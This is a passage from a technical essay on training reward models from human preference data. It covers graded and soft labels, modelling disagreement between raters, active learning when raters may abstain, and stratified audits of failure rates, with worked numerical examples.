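Developers often ask raters how much better the preferred output is. They can then require a larger estimated gap in quality for strong preferences, give strong preferences more weight, or turn each grade into a probability, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". Each method requires the developer to choose the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the thresholds between grades during training. For example, the learned thresholds might show that raters tend to say "slightly better" when the estimated gap is between 0.4 and 1.1.

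With one language model and dataset, this method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. When it was wrong, its average score gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. Some of the difference in gaps may come from the scale of the scores, because the method penalises large thresholds, which tends to shrink all the gaps. Its main version had a higher RewardBench average than all the simpler ways of using grades in only three of six combinations of model and dataset.

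The method was also robust to noise. Shifting every label by one grade or replacing a quarter of the labels at random barely changed the results. This is reassuring about raters who use the scale differently or click carelessly, but not about errors that raters share.

Some evidence suggests that the grades reflect how firmly people hold their preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 comparisons a second time. They preferred the same response in 74% of the cases they had first graded "much better" and 59% of those they had graded "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance, and repeating a choice doesn't make it correct. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" answers, which applies the confidence rule again.

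These grades measure how much better an output seems, not how sure the rater is. Someone who suspects that a formula is badly wrong but can't confirm it must either rate the other output "much better", which claims more than they know, or "slightly better", which plays down a possibly serious error. A separate question about confidence, like the one the researchers in TASTE answered, would let them report both how serious the error seems and how unsure they are.

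### What to do with a 3–2 vote

Suppose three of five raters prefer output A and two prefer B. The developer can record a hard label, which says only that A won, or a soft label of 0.6, which keeps the split. With the soft label, the reward model's loss on this pair is

loss = −0.6 × log(predicted chance of A) − 0.4 × log(predicted chance of B)

This is lowest when the predicted chance of A is 60%, which corresponds to an estimated reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a hard label, the loss is just −log(predicted chance of A), which keeps falling as the gap grows:

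| Estimated gap | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the hard label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.00005 |

So training on a single hard label widens the gap without limit unless something restrains it. In practice, the gap usually stays limited because the same weights have to fit thousands of other pairs, training stops after a few passes, and developers often penalise large weights or scores. With a soft label, the data itself limits the gap. Training on all five votes separately has the same effect, because the two votes for B narrow the gap.

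Soft labels don't help with a unanimous vote, since a 5–0 result gives a label of 1. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote to each side. The 5–0 vote then becomes 6–1, with an estimated gap of 1.8, and the 3–2 vote becomes 4–3, with a gap of 0.29.

Five votes also measure wider opinion only roughly. The errors average out over many pairs if the labels are right on average, which is the main assumption of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

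Under this assumption, finer answers are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people would choose A over B if they had to pick. Scored as 1 for A and 0 for B, their answers have a variance of 0.16. Now suppose they may also answer "same", scored as 0.5, and 60% choose A while 40% choose "same". The average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06, so the developer needs fewer than half as many answers for the same precision. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, using finer scales and including a certain proportion of ties each produced better reward models.

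Averaging worked well for the ox because people guessed too high about as often as too low. But a hidden difference can push most raters the same way. If all eight raters who skipped testing the loan formulas had chosen the wrong one, the soft label for the correct formula would be 0.2 and its estimated gap would be −1.4. That is less harmful than a hard label for the wrong formula, but the reward model would still learn to score the wrong formula higher.

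The measured benefits of soft labels are small so far. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among MultiPref's raters as soft labels and gained 0.2 percentage points on new MultiPref pairs and 0.5 on a RewardBench test, though either gain could be due to chance.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A soft label of 0.5 looks the same whether raters are indifferent or strongly divided. To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts each response's average reward and how much that reward varies between raters. The model treats the gap between two responses' rewards as a draw from a bell curve. A gap within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

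Suppose the average gap is zero for both the birthday messages and the dementia advice, but its standard deviation is 0.3 for the messages and 3 for the advice. The model would predict that 90% of raters call the messages a tie, while only 13% call the advice a tie and about 31% report a significant preference in each direction.

In tests, this model picked the preferred response about as often as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and was better at identifying cases where raters strongly disagreed. Its AUROC for identifying them was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while the Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. A related model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a newer design that also predicts a probability for each rating.

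An AUROC of 0.615 is not far above guessing, so the model would be a weak filter, though it might help decide which pairs need more raters. An earlier method, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, scored 0.549 and 0.573 and was also much worse at picking the preferred response. The earlier method differed in another way too, but the comparison suggests that ties and preference strength are worth recording.

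The top grade also limits what these models can learn. In the charity message example, about a third of readers found the light-hearted version hurtful, and their true gap was 10. On this scale, they would give the same answer as someone with a gap of 2.

### When abstaining helps to find the boundary

Active learning theory gives a stronger reason to let raters abstain. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies an algorithm that looks for a boundary by asking raters who may answer wrongly or not at all.

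In the earlier search for the number of extra words a typical rater will accept, between 0 and 1,024, the algorithm queries raters at 256, 512 and 768 words. If raters abstain 30% of the time at 256 words and 60% at 512, the limit must be closer to 512, assuming they abstain more often the closer a question is to their limit. The algorithm can then rule out everything below 256 and repeat the process on the remaining range. Because the search uses only abstention rates, it would work even if the answers raters do give were coin flips.

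To see why abstaining beats guessing, put the boundary on a scale from 0 to 1 and consider questions 0.01 away from it. Suppose a rater knows the answer to 1% of these questions. If they have to guess the rest, they are right 50.5% of the time, and finding the boundary to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 questions. If they abstain instead, it takes on the order of 100, because nothing obscures the few answers they know. (These figures leave out constants and slowly growing terms.)

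In that example, the developer could discard the abstentions and still do well, because the remaining answers are all correct. Learning from the abstentions matters more when those answers are unreliable. Suppose a rater abstains on 99% of questions at that distance and is right on only 50.5% of the rest. An algorithm that uses only the answers would need on the order of 1,000,000 questions, while one that also learns from the abstentions would need on the order of 100.

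All of this depends on abstentions becoming steadily more common towards the boundary. Yan and colleagues give an example in which raters abstain 68% of the time throughout a stretch around the boundary, so an algorithm can't use the abstentions to tell where in that stretch the boundary lies. Differences that raters can't see cause a worse problem. The loan formulas are far from equally good, yet most honest raters would abstain, and an algorithm that took abstentions as a sign of a near-equal pair would wrongly treat the formulas as about equally good.

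*Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) deals with gaps in a rater's knowledge by estimating how likely the rater is to abstain and using that estimate to choose questions. It also suggests combining answers from several raters, which helps if they know different things. If they all have the same gap, the algorithm may avoid that subject altogether. For a safety check, the developer should instead send those cases to someone who can judge them.

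### Auditing the hard cases

A developer can choose training questions that are informative or cheap to label, and can leave out answers that would mislead the reward model. But to estimate how often a system fails, the developer needs a random sample in which every kind of output has a known chance of selection. These audit cases also need to stay out of training, or the system may improve on them without improving elsewhere.

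"Can't tell" answers are useful for planning such an audit. Suppose raters look at a large random sample of outputs and can confidently judge 80% of them. The developer then draws 900 cases at random from that group and 100 from the rest, which go to experts with more time:

| | Share of all outputs | Cases checked | Failures found | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters can judge | 80% | 900 | 9 | 1% |
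| Raters can't judge | 20% | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The overall failure rate has to weight each group by its share of the outputs:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%

Pooling all the cases would give 17 failures in 1,000, or 1.7%. That is too low because the hard cases are a fifth of the outputs but only a tenth of the sample. Checking only the cases that raters can judge would give 1%.

The estimate of 2.4% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, and four-fifths of the variance comes from the 100 hard cases. With 600 easy cases and 400 hard ones, the margin would fall to about 0.8 points. But if an expert's verdict costs ten times as much as a rater's, the original split is close to the best use of the money.

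Even a small expert sample greatly reduces uncertainty about the hard cases. If the experts had found no failures in their 100 cases, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate among hard cases was below about 3%. Hard cases would then add at most about 0.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate, compared with up to 20 if nobody checked them.

The 1% figure for the easier cases still depends on raters' confident verdicts. Suppose experts recheck 100 randomly chosen easier cases that raters had passed and find three failures. The estimated failure rate for the easier cases would rise from 1% to about 4%, and the overall rate from 2.4% to about 4.8%.

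### Cases that experts can't judge

Experts may also have to answer "can't tell". Suppose they find eight failures among the 100 hard cases but can't judge another 15. The failure rate among the hard cases sampled could then be from 8% to 23%, depending on how many of those 15 are failures. The overall estimate then ranges from 2.4% to 5.4%, before allowing for sampling error. The developer should report the whole range, because leaving out the 15 cases would mean assuming that they fail about as often as the others.

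More cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. The developer would need a new test, a better way to split the question, or the actual outcome.

Errors that everyone shares don't widen the range. If raters and experts all accept the same false answer, nobody clicks "can't tell", the soft label is 1, the predicted spread is narrow, and the audit records a success.
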